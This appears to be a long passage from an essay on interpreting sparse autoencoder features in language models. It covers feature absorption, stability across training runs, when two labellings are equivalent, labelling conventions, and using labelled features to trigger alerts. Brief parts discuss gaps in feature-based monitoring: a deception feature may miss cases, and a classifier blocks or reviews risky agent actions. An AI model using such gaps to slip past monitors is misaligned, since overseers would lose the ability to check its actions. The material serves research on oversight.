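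Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial example with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned to switch off the more general feature whenever the narrower one occurred. In the language model, removing the "short" feature interfered with the model's ability to identify the word's first letter. If the researchers first took out the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had little effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

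For D, absorption might mean that a separate feature for the word "indemnity" activates instead of D whenever that word appears in a contract. The label "legal contracts" would then fail in some of the cases it covers, and the exceptions would look arbitrary. An accurate label might have to be "legal contracts, except at the words *indemnity*, *escrow* and *lien*". D's top contexts would not reveal these exceptions, since they include only places where D is active. A detection test might also miss them unless the tester happened to choose those words. The label "indemnity" on the other feature would be incomplete too, because that feature would also carry the general information that the text is a contract.

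Someone who monitors a network with D therefore can't conclude that the network has failed to detect a contract just because D doesn't flag one. The same applies to features for deception or bias, where a missed case could do more harm.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers have hoped to list all of a network's features and check whether each is safe. This would work only if the network consisted entirely of discrete features that people can understand. Lewis Smith calls this assumption the strong feature hypothesis and argued in 2024 that it is probably false. He accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many interesting things as directions. The strong version adds that they represent everything this way and that each direction has a single simple meaning.

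Smith doubts that there is a fixed set of simple meanings for directions to represent. "Dog" seems simple, but it covers many breeds, and nothing obvious determines whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. Making the dictionary larger doesn't settle this, because an SAE with enough features could give every piece of training data its own feature, which would be extremely precise but explain almost nothing.

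He also argues that some internal items may have a clear function without representing anything in the text. Many programs use a counter to track how many times they have repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, its top contexts might look random, and people could understand it only by learning how the rest of the network used it. A labeller who expected it to represent a subject, such as contracts, would either give up or invent one.

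His most far-reaching objection is that a system can use knowledge that it doesn't store in any particular place. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched thousands of possible continuations. It stores the choice somewhere, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the operation of the whole program. If language models hold some knowledge in this way, a complete list of their features would omit it.

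Smith's argument undermines the inference from a full catalogue of features to a full understanding of the network. It also means that a network may have a capacity even if no feature in the catalogue is named for it. The argument doesn't count against individual labels, since D could be active on contracts and almost nothing else even if half of what the network does involves no discrete features. However, the argument is largely about what is possible, and doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is stored in this diffuse way.

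Scientists who use neural networks to make discoveries face a related problem. In *Who Makes the Choice?*, Yao and Hagar (2023) distinguish scientists who treat a network as a black box and use only its outputs from those who try to learn from the features it has captured. They argue that the second group has to choose among mathematical features, diagnostic features and real-world features, and that the choice is not unique. For D, we could separate its row of numbers, the pattern a labeller sees in its top contexts, and the contracts themselves. Different SAEs supply different rows, and each row may suggest more than one pattern, so we choose both a row and a pattern before saying anything about contracts.

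### Whether better training removes the disagreement

Song and colleagues reply to pessimists that inconsistency between dictionaries is partly a fault of current methods. Under certain conditions, data provably determine a sparse dictionary up to the order and scale of its features, and the team argues that TopK SAEs can come close to meeting those conditions. In an artificial test where the SAE had exactly as many features as the data, a TopK SAE recovered the true directions with a mean similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary ReLU SAE.

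The results on real models are less tidy. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
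|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (trained for several values of k at once) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ordinary SAE was the most stable here, as Paulo and Belrose had also found, but Song and colleagues got the highest consistency from TopK. This may be partly because their ordinary SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the mean score for that type. In the table, the types that explain more of the variation are less stable. More training helped, but about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The resulting dictionary was more stable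 than usual and nearly as accurate.

Even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't show that the features are the right ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that recurrence "alone does not validate their meaning". Every run may absorb "starts with S" into "short", for example, because all of them are rewarded for sparsity in the same way. Runs can also disagree without being wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features for data with only 80 true ones, the true directions had close matches in the dictionary (0.95), but separate runs agreed less with each other (0.77). An SAE with more features than it needs can learn several good approximations to one true feature, and different runs learn different ones.

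### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation for the disagreement: separate runs can divide the same part of activation space into different directions. For example, one run might learn directions pointing to 12 and 2 on a clock face, and another might learn directions pointing to 4 and 6. The closest two, at 2 and 4, are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is too low to count as a match, but both pairs span the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features from one run lay mostly in a part of activation space that also accounted well for the unstable features from other runs.

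The researchers reproduced this effect with artificial data containing 80 features with their own directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This experiment shows that a shared plane is enough to cause instability, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show a shared plane causes every case in real models.

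If the explanation is right, a label for an unstable feature may be attached to too small a unit. For example, the network may have a definite region for word fragments without having a definite feature for the fragment "ing". Many of the unstable features were for word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing a group of unstable features also damaged the model's predictions less than removing a group of stable features a quarter of the size.

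Stability across seeds can also distinguish a trained network from a random one, which label scores often can't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. A feature that recurs across seeds in a trained network is therefore better evidence of something the network has learned than a high-scoring label is.

### Several maps of one territory

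Two dictionaries may have few directions in common and still both have accurate labels. "Blue" and "square" can be true labels in the dictionary with six features, and "blue square" can be a true label in the one with nine. The two sets of labels are compatible because we can translate between them. The "blue square" feature is active when the "blue" and "square" features are both active.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found a real case of this kind. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, and built a dictionary by hand from three properties of each sentence: who receives the object, who gives it, and the order of the names. They also tried a different set of properties, which ended up approximating the same features through something like a change of variables.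 They therefore test SAEs by whether the SAEs' features let someone predict and edit the model's behaviour on the task, without assuming one correct set of directions.

This reply protects labels that describe when a feature is active, but anyone who accepts that other dictionaries are equally good can't also claim that one dictionary shows the network's only real units. Suppose that D reappears in nine runs out of ten at one dictionary size, and that larger dictionaries have separate features for leases and employment contracts instead. A researcher can say that the network's activations distinguish contracts from other text, and that D is one reliable way to pick out the difference. But she has no grounds for saying that the network's own unit is the contract rather than the lease.

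## When two labellings assign the same concepts

Two researchers who use the same dictionary can disagree about its labels. Suppose one labels D "legal contracts" and the other labels it "formal promises". They compare the labels on 100 passages, of which 40 come from leases, employment contracts and terms of sale, 5 from wedding vows, and 55 from recipes, news and novels. Both labels fit the 40 contract passages, since people who sign a contract formally promise to do something, and neither fits the 55 passages from recipes, news and novels. Only "formal promises" fits the vows, so the labels agree on 95 of the 100 passages.

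Whether the researchers disagree about D or only about words depends on what makes two labels the same. There are at least four possible criteria, given here from weakest to strongest. The labels could have similar wording, apply to the same passages in a stated collection, or lead to the same predictions about interventions. The strongest criterion is that we can translate each researcher's whole labelling into the other's without losing any result. (This ordering is an analysis, not an established scheme.)

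### Wording and extension

Wording is a poor guide to whether two labels assign the same concept. "Legal contracts" and "formal promises" have no words in common, but neither do "leases" and "tenancy agreements", which mean nearly the same thing. Conversely, the experts in McCann's study gave 101 features the same label, "plural nouns", although they knew that some of them behaved differently.

A better test is to compare the labels' extensions, the sets of cases to which they apply. Here the extensions differ by five vows, but the rate of agreement depends on the collection. Without the vows, the labels would agree on every passage, and in a collection of 50 contracts and 50 vows they would agree on only half. The figure of 95% also depends heavily on the recipes, news and novels, which count as agreement because neither label fits them. Of the 45 passages that at least one label fits, both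 fit 40, or 89%.

These figures don't show which label is right, because they compare the labels with each other and not with D. The researchers run the vows through the network. Suppose D's activation is above 1 on all five. This favours "formal promises", but the other researcher can reply that marriage is a legal contract. They need new inputs that clearly fit only one label, such as a Scout's promise, which is formal but not a contract, or a text message agreeing to buy a used bicycle for $50, which is usually a binding contract but hardly formal.

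| D on Scouts' promises | D on bicycle messages | Label the results favour |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Active | "Legal contracts", if marriage counts as one |
| Active | Inactive | "Formal promises" |
| Active | Active | Something broader, such as "promises" |
| Inactive | Inactive | Something narrower, such as "formal contracts" |

The researchers could settle their disagreement by testing D on a few dozen vows and a few dozen bicycle messages. The disagreement is factual because their labels lead them to expect different activity on these inputs. If both had expected D to be active on vows and inactive on bicycle messages, they would have disagreed only about what to call D.

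### The same predictions under intervention

Two labels can fit exactly the same cases and still describe different properties. Philosophers often use the example of hearts and kidneys. If every animal with a heart also has kidneys, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" apply to the same animals. But if a surgeon removes an animal's kidneys, only "has a heart" still applies to it.

Researchers can look for a similar difference by intervening on D. For example, they could steer along D while the model continues the sentence "On their wedding day, he told her". The model might write about a prenuptial agreement if D promotes legal contracts, or write a vow if D promotes formal promises. They could also suppress D while the model is completing a vow. This should change the vow if D is for formal promises, but not if it is only for contracts.

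The labels alone don't give these predictions, because a feature doesn't always promote what it detects. The feature that responded to "primary", for example, produced "school". Both researchers therefore have to state what they expect D to do before the test can compare their labels. If they intend the labels only as claims about when D is active, this criterion can't compare them.

### Translating a whole labelling

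Philosophers of science have long asked when two theories are theoretically equivalent, meaning that they are really the same theory. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (2021) recounts Quine's discussion of theories that differ only because someone has switched their terms. If a physicist exchanged the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a textbook, the new book would contradict the old one, but only in words. If the numbers of D and feature 88 were exchanged throughout a catalogue, the new catalogue would differ from the original in the same harmless way.

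Theories that agree on the evidence aren't necessarily equivalent, because they can still make different claims about the world. *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (2018) explains that both Quine and Clark Glymour wanted a stricter standard for this reason. Under Glymour's standard, definitional equivalence, we add to each theory definitions of the other's terms, and the two theories are equivalent if the enlarged theories are logically equivalent. In *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, Barrett and Halvorson found that Quine's own criterion is unsatisfactory and that repairing it to suit his original purpose turns it into Glymour's.

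The dictionaries for coloured shapes meet Glymour's standard, at least in describing which shapes activate which features. "Blue square" becomes "blue and square" in the smaller dictionary, and "blue" becomes "blue square, blue circle or blue triangle" in the larger one. If we translate "blue" into the larger dictionary and back, we get "blue and either square, circle or triangle". This is equivalent to "blue", because every shape in the example is one of the three.

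Two theories can be translated into each other and still differ, because translating a term there and back may not return the same term. *Ramsey equivalence* (2017) gives an example. One theory has the terms Q and R, and claims that every Q is R. The other has only the term P and makes no substantive claim. If we translate both Q and R as P, the first theory's claim becomes "every P is P", which is true. We can also translate P as Q, because the second theory has no substantive claim to preserve. But R is then translated as P and back as Q, so the difference between Q and R is lost.

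Translating one catalogue of labels into another can easily lose a distinction without making any statement false. Suppose one catalogue lists a feature for leases and a feature for contracts, with a note that the contracts feature is active whenever the leases feature is. A second catalogue has one feature for contracts and none for leases. If a researcher translates both features in the first catalogue as the contracts feature in the second, nothing in the first becomes false. She may conclude that the catalogues are equivalent, even though nobody could use the second to find leases.

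Translating from one labelling to another and back without loss doesn't guarantee that the two are equivalent. According to *Dualities in Physics* (2025), Glymour explicitly offered his criterion as necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that theories about different subjects can have the same form. If we translate "raven" as "swan" and "black" as "white", "all ravens are black" becomes "all swans are white". People who compare labellings should therefore keep the ordinary words fixed and translate only the names of features. For example, "contract" must remain "contract", whichever feature or combination of features it is assigned to.

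The strongest criterion also covers results other than activity. Steering along a "blue square" feature might not have the same effect as steering along "blue" and "square" together. If the effects differ, the two dictionaries are equivalent as descriptions of when features are active, but not as guides to steering.

Philosophers have not agreed on a single standard for when two theories are equivalent. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) argues that definitional equivalence is too strict and categorical equivalence too liberal. Another proposal, which *Respecting Boundaries* (2023) calls interpretational equivalence, treats theories as equivalent when they justify all the same claims about the phenomena. This standard may be closest to what a catalogue's users want, since they mainly need to know whether it matters which catalogue they use.

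### Why removing the technical terms doesn't help

One way to compare two labellings is to replace each feature name with "some feature", which turns each labelling into a Ramsey sentence, and treat the labellings as equivalent if their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. *Ramsey equivalence* argues that this is an implausible test for theories, however we interpret "some".

If "some property" can mean any collection of things, Newman's objection applies and the test is too weak. Two theories then pass whenever they allow the same observable patterns among the same number of things.

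If the properties instead have to come from a fixed list, as features come from a dictionary, the test is too strict. Suppose one theory is "something is F" and another is "something is not G". If we define G as "not F", they are the same theory in different notation. But their Ramsey sentences are "there is a property on the list that something has" and "there is a property on the list that something lacks". If the only property on the list is one that everything has, the first sentence is true and the second is false.

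A compromise is to add to the list every property definable from those already on it. The theories about F and G then pass, as they should, but so do the theories about P, Q and R, which shouldn't. If the rules for definitions are loose enough, the list can also grow to include nearly every collection, and Newman's objection applies again.

The paper suggests that it may be better for philosophers to begin by saying when two theories have the same content, instead of writing down the content of each theory and then comparing, as they have tried to do. Similarly, the two researchers can find out whether their labels for D are equivalent without first settling what D represents.

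### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva apply this approach to whole networks. They want to know whether two networks perform a task by the same algorithm, even if nobody knows what the algorithm is. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how the network works. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

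Nobody can list all the implementations, so the researchers use a sample. They find components of a network that don't affect how it does the task, and alter them to make a variant that should use the same algorithm. They then check whether the network's activations are closer to those of its variant or those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear function can predict each from the other. They repeat this many times, starting from each network in turn.

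If the two networks use the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|

where q is the share of comparisons in which the network's own variant is closer. If q is 0.55, congruity is 0.90. If q is 0.95, it is only 0.10.

They first tested the method where they knew the right answer. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting the list and two based on counting or finding duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the groups, so the score also seems to measure how similar two different algorithms are.

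They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with two names. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different components for it. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier finding, although two of the Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and the researchers don't know why.

They also prove that the comparison requires a fixed level of detail. We can describe any network as a single step from input to output, and two networks that always give the same answers share that description. So if having the same interpretation means only that *some* shared description exists, any two networks that behave alike have the same interpretation. In practice the researchers set the level of detail when they choose which components to alter, and a different choice could give a different result.

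The method's definition of equivalence is useful for labels, although the method doesn't compare words. Under this definition, "legal contracts" and "formal promises" are equivalent only if each correctly describes every feature that the other does. A feature that is active on contracts and bicycle messages but not on vows shows that they are not equivalent, even if that feature is in another dictionary. This is stricter than asking whether both labels are accurate for D, because D might only ever receive leases.

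### Aligning concepts without using their names

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) compare the concepts in different networks and layers without assuming that each concept is a direction. They define a concept as a dense group of activations, which may lie along a curved surface (a manifold). They record a layer's activations at 100,000 tokens, reduce each activation to 50 numbers with one algorithm, and find the groups with another. Each token gets a degree of membership in each concept. The median share of tokens that belonged to any concept was about 45%.

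Two sets of concepts can be compared by looking at pairs of tokens. The sets disagree about a pair if one puts both tokens in the same concept and the other separates them. Disagreement can be partial, because a token can belong to a concept to some degree. The alignment score is 1 minus the average disagreement.

We can calculate a simple version for D by using each label to divide the 100 passages into those it fits and those it doesn't. "Legal contracts" puts the five vows with the recipes, news and novels, while "formal promises" puts them with the contracts. The two groupings therefore differ on every pair made up of a vow and a passage that isn't a vow, which is 5 × 95 = 475 pairs. There are 4,950 pairs in total, so the score is 1 − 475/4,950, or about 0.90.

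This calculation doesn't use the words "contract" and "promise". If a third researcher made the same division as the first but attached the label "legal contracts" to the recipes, news, novels and vows, their score would be a perfect 1. The score measures whether people or networks group things the same way, not whether they describe the groups correctly.

The scores were highest between neighbouring layers, as one would expect. Qwen models of different sizes aligned strongly with each other, but a Qwen model and a Llama model aligned only weakly. The team also examined Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released every stage of its training. Scores between stages stayed above 0.8, although most dropped between layers 14 and 15. The largest change came when the base model was first trained on example answers.

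A separate test measured how much English sentences and their Mandarin translations share concepts. For Qwen3-4B the overlap was 0.245, compared with 0.196 for sentences paired at random. For GPT-2, which learned mostly from English, the figures were 0.141 and 0.140.

Two labellings can score highly without agreeing about concepts, so a score of 0.8 does not mean 80% agreement. If two unrelated methods each divide tokens at random into 100 equal groups, almost every pair of tokens is apart in both, and the score is about 0.98. Tokens that belong to no concept also count as alike, so the score rises when two networks leave out the same tokens. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing pairs of layers or networks than as absolute measures.

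A language model wrote a name of two to six words for each concept, but the team calls these names "hypotheses for inspection" and did not use them to find or align concepts. When the same model classified each concept as a matter of meaning, grammar or both, it saw example tokens and sentences but not the names. A misleading name therefore could not influence the classification, although the model could still misunderstand the examples in the same way both times.

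The alignment did not use the concepts' names, so the team could compare the names afterwards. They paired concepts from two stages of Tulu 3, one after training on example answers and the other after training on people's preferences between answers. A lower score means a closer match.

| Layer | Name at the earlier stage | Name at the later stage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Month names | Month names | 0.00013 |
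| 15 | Name beginnings | Equality symbols | 0.00007 |
| 15 | Past tense verbs | Past tense verbs | 0.0049 |
| 15 | Government bodies | Building materials | 0.0045 |

The two concepts named "past tense verbs" match each other about 70 times worse than "name beginnings" and "equality symbols" do. So two concepts can share a name without grouping similar things, or group similar things under different names. Specht and colleagues interpret the odd pairs at layer 15 as a sign that the second stage of training changed which concepts the layer represents.

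Alternatively, some of these matches may be wrong. The cost is an average over all pairs of tokens, and a rare concept affects few pairs. Suppose two concepts have 50 tokens each out of 100,000, the smallest size the method allows, and share none. If membership were all or nothing, the formula would give a cost of about 0.001, and partial membership could lower it further. A low cost may therefore mean only that both concepts are rare. To tell whether "name beginnings" and "equality symbols" are two names for one concept, a researcher would have to check how many tokens they share.

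### Quine's linguist

Quine would have doubted that all this evidence could single out one correct label. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist learning a completely unfamiliar language whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "gavagai" could also mean "still-attached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts and stages, so the linguist can't tell which meaning is right by pointing.

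The linguist cannot settle what "gavagai" means by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because he must first translate "the same as". Someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate that phrase as "part of the same rabbit as". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact to make one of them right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

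The label "parts of legal contracts" is a similar rival to "legal contracts". Every 32-token passage from a lease is part of a contract, so both labels fit the same passages.

An interpretability researcher has evidence that the linguist lacks, because she can rerun the network on the same text, change one value inside the network, and observe the effect. To find out whether D responds to contracts as documents or to clauses that sound contractual, she can keep the words of a clause and replace the information the network carries forward from earlier pages with information from a recipe book. "Contractual clauses" is the better label if D stays active, but if D switches off, its response depends on the surrounding document.

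These interventions address the worry that top contexts are too little evidence for a label. They don't refute Quine, who thought translation would remain indeterminate even if we knew all the physical facts. If two labels lead to the same predictions under every intervention, no experiment on the network can separate them. For someone who uses the catalogue to monitor or steer a model, such labels differ only in wording. Someone who believes D represents contracts and not their parts would have to look elsewhere for the difference, perhaps in how training produced D.

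Sun and Toneva's proof also shows that intervention results can distinguish two interpretations of a network only after researchers have fixed the level of detail and the translations they will allow. The linguist has too little evidence, and he also lacks agreed restrictions of this kind.

### What a fair comparison must report

Anyone who claims that two labellings agree should report the inputs used to compare them. For D, this means reporting the 40 contracts, 5 vows and 55 other passages, the threshold for activity, and whether anyone tried cases chosen to separate the labels. If the collection had contained no vows, readers would need to know that agreement on vows was untested.

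Researchers should also list the layer and strength of each intervention and say what each labeller expected it to do. Agreement after steering at one coefficient doesn't show agreement at others. If the researchers made no interventions, the comparison can support a claim about when features are active, but not about what they do.

A sufficiently free translation can make any two labellings agree. Twenty features that can each be on or off have more than a million combinations, so each of the 100 passages could have its own. A researcher could then translate "legal contracts" as a list of the 40 combinations that occur on contracts. This translation would fit all 100 passages but would not help with new ones. She should say whether a label may correspond to one feature only or to a combination, limit the length of the combinations, and test the translation on new text.

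Finally, researchers comparing two labellings should report how they handled features with no match. Specht and colleagues let a concept remain unmatched for a fixed penalty of 0.0025. Some of the pairs they list have penalties nearly twice that, presumably because leaving both concepts unmatched would incur the fixed penalty twice. A different fixed penalty would have produced a different list of matches.

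Suppose that two dictionaries have 1,000 features each, that 600 pairs match, and that the labels agree for 540 of those pairs. Agreement is then 90% for the matched pairs, but this figure leaves out 800 features. If we count every unmatched feature as a disagreement, agreement falls to 540 out of 1,400, or 39%. That may be too low, because some of the 800 may correspond to combinations of features in the other dictionary, as "blue square" does, while others may have no equivalent there. The researcher should count these cases separately, since only the combinations can be translated.

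## How labels are chosen and used in practice

Researchers who label features have to decide many things that no experiment on the network can settle, such as how long a label may be and whether to write "leases" or "tenancy agreements". Companies that use labelled features also have to decide what their staff should do when a feature is active. How people make these decisions, and what they do when a label fails, is evidence about whether they treat labels as descriptions, names or instructions.

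### Conventions and their alternatives

David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in a 1969 book. One of his examples is the telephone service in his home town, which cut off local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited, but it hardly mattered which of them rang. Suppose the custom is that the original caller rings back. People follow it because they expect others to, and they would follow the opposite custom if they expected that instead. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that people follow for this reason, whether or not they ever agreed to it, and that has an alternative that would have worked about as well.

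*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to name groups of features, with a rule for choosing between synonyms. If a group makes the word "Texas" less likely, an annotator could call it "suppress Texas", "inhibit Texas" or "anti-Texas", but the rule is always to write "suppress". The other words would have worked equally well, but someone searching many annotations needs a single term. The rule is so far only a house style. It would become a convention in Lewis's sense if other researchers wrote "suppress" because they expected their readers to look for it.

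Lewis's criterion also limits how much of the choice of label is conventional. For D, "legal contracts" and "contracts (legal)" serve equally well. "Sea shanties" would too if people needed only a name that distinguishes D from feature 88. But with that label, anyone who searched the catalogue for contracts would miss D, and anyone who read the label would guess wrongly about when D is active. "Sea shanties" is worse for these purposes because of when D is active, which is not a matter of convention.

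### What labellers choose

A labeller can find only the concepts in her vocabulary. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a method that compares the part of a picture to which a neuron responds with the parts that another program has marked as, for example, "airplane". That program can mark only a fixed list of concepts, so if the neuron responds to something else, the method can't find it and may give the neuron a similar but wrong label. Räz relates this to van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation in a bad lot may still be false. People who inspect the pictures aren't limited to the list, but they may see an airplane where the network responds to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

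In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) tried not to impose their own vocabulary when labelling the features of a language model they had trained to write novels. Another language model read 3,600 samples of the first model's output and proposed labels for recurring patterns. A program grouped labels with similar meanings, and a language model merged the duplicates, which left 1,632 labels. That number still depends on how similar the researchers required two labels to be before the program grouped them.

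The right level of detail for a label depends partly on what people need. Räz uses a study of colour words by Zaslavsky and colleagues to think about concepts inside networks. Some languages have more colour words than others. The researchers compared how speakers divide a standard colour chart with the divisions that would, in theory, be most accurate for a vocabulary of a given complexity, and found a close match. The number of colour words therefore seems to reflect how precisely a community needs to talk about colour, but the boundaries between them are not arbitrary. The same reasoning applies to labels. A company that handles only leases has good reason to want finer labels than "legal contracts", but D's activity still determines which of those labels are accurate.

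Researchers also choose thresholds and dictionary sizes, and these choices affect which labels are accurate. Zierstek and colleagues chose a dictionary of 82,944 features, with 64 active at a time, but they still had to find out whether any feature responded to danger or secrets.

### Written rules for labels

Attribution graphs trace how features influence each other and the output while a model processes one prompt. A graph can contain hundreds of features, so researchers sort them into groups and name each group. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one group might be named "Texas", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "Austin". Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel and colleagues, whose features come from transcoders (close relatives of SAEs), gave this work to OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini, with unusually detailed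 instructions. This cost about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

Some of the rules are for the reader's convenience. Group names can have at most five words and should use everyday vocabulary, which excludes "copula" and "morpheme". Feature descriptions should be short fragments without hedging. The model leaves most grammatical patterns out of the groups, so the network may have used grammar even when no group shows it. The level of detail depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, the neighbouring southern states can share a group while Texas has its own.

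Other rules set a standard of evidence. For example, a feature can be labeled "say capital city" if it is active just before the names of capital cities and makes the network more likely to output one. Under the instructions, "say X" is a stronger claim than "X" and can be used only when the evidence is consistent. This rule makes sense only if the label is a description, because a name needs no evidence.

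The rules for "say X" labels contain two tests that can conflict if we apply them strictly. The first depends on the words on which the feature is most active. If these words have content of their own, the label should name the concept directly, and if they are words like "in" and "the", the label can be "say" followed by whatever comes next. The second depends on the output and gives "say X" to features that consistently promote a particular next word. One of Patel and colleagues' examples is a feature that is active on the names of states and promotes "governor". Its label should be about states by the first test and "say governor" by the second, and the model wrote "say governor". As with Carnap's pairs of tests, one such feature shows that at least one of the two rules must change.

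Quine doubted that truth by meaning could be separated from truth by fact, and he had similar doubts about truth by convention. In "Truth by Convention" (1936), he considered the view that logic is true because people have adopted conventions. He objected that people could adopt the laws of physics in the same way, so adoption by convention doesn't distinguish logic from physics. He also pointed out that people need logic to work out what their conventions imply. He later added that adoption by convention is an event in a sentence's history and not a lasting property.

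If everyone accepts in ten years that "say" features are most active just before the word they promote, nobody will be able to tell from that sentence alone whether it began as a labelling rule or a discovery. They will have to look up who introduced it and why. This is easy to do now because the rules are new and written down.

### Annotations by people and by models

Patel and colleagues compared their model's groups with groups that people had made for 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and picked the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it picked the five texts out of ten that activated features in the group.

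| Who made the groups | Right feature chosen | Right texts chosen | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Model, given the 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Model, given the top 100 | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Model, given all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The model's groups did about as well as the human ones on texts and better on features. The rows for 50 and 100 features are the fairest comparison, because those groups are closest in size to the human ones. In the feature test, however, the wrong options came from features outside any group. People had grouped only about 34 features per graph, so a Texas feature they had left out could appear as a wrong option for their own "Texas" group.

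A language model wrote the descriptions of both sets of groups, so the comparison doesn't test how well people word labels. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and model-written labels for a few features active on the word "growing". One human label missed a subtlety that the model-written label included. But the feature's top contexts suggested that the model-written label was also partly wrong, since the feature seemed to respond to verbs used with parts of the body. More detailed labels give more information but can be wrong in more ways.

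Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and the model made a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of them. A program looked for these groups by searching their labels for the expected word. It could miss an accurate label in a different grammatical form, as with "Portugal" and "Portuguese", so the researchers corrected the count by hand. They then showed that, regardless of how the groups were labeled, suppressing them made the right answer less likely and doubling their activity made it more likely.

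### Descriptions, instructions and alerts

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If his list has "butter" on it, he has made a mistake, and changing the list afterwards won't correct it. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective can correct it by changing the word. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A description should match the world, whereas someone following an instruction should make the world match the instruction.

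Naming differs from both. John Searle pointed out that some statements become true by being made, as when an official names a ship. When a catalogue's editor enters "legal contracts" as D's name, it becomes D's name regardless of what D responds to.

Suppose a company's software displays "Legal contract: send to the lawyers" whenever D's activation is above 1. The message contains a description and an instruction. If the text is a recipe, the description is false whether or not a clerk follows the instruction and sends it to the lawyers.

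The best threshold for an alert also depends on more than the accuracy of the label. In the earlier test of 1,000 passages, 50 were contracts. Suppose it costs the company $5 to have a lawyer read a passage:

| Alert when D is above | Passages to read | Contracts missed | Total if a missed contract costs $100 | Total if a missed contract costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 8 | $1,250 | $490 |
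| 1 | 40 | 20 | $2,200 | $300 |
| 2 | 12 | 38 | $3,860 | $250 |

The lowest threshold is cheapest if missing a contract is expensive, and the highest is cheapest otherwise. D is the same in the last two columns, so a company can have good reason to change its instruction without learning anything new about the feature.

### Labels as anchors

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, language models that use external tools such as a search engine or an email program. Before the agent acts, one classifier uses the model's features to predict whether it needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next action is low, medium or high risk. The monitor would then allow, review or block the action. A language model labelled some of the most influential features, and Tatsat and Shater describe these labels as "brief interpretability anchors, not as definitive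 names".

The classifiers use the features' activations, not their labels. One feature of GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, is labelled "legal and formal language" in one of the paper's tables and "legal / formal policy language" in another. The difference is harmless if a label is only a reminder of what someone saw in the contexts that activate the feature most strongly.

But the labels also have a more demanding use, which is to help auditors inspect the classifier. Classifiers that used the raw activations were better at predicting whether the agent needed a tool, with 81.8% accuracy compared with 75.3% for GPT-OSS, and 81.0% compared with 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Tatsat and Shater kept the less accurate version largely because auditors can inspect its features. Some of that inspection doesn't need labels, such as finding which layers matter or removing features to see whether the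 prediction changes. The rest does, and an auditor learns something from "usernames, passwords, authentication" only if that label is roughly true, so a set of arbitrary names would not justify losing several points of accuracy.

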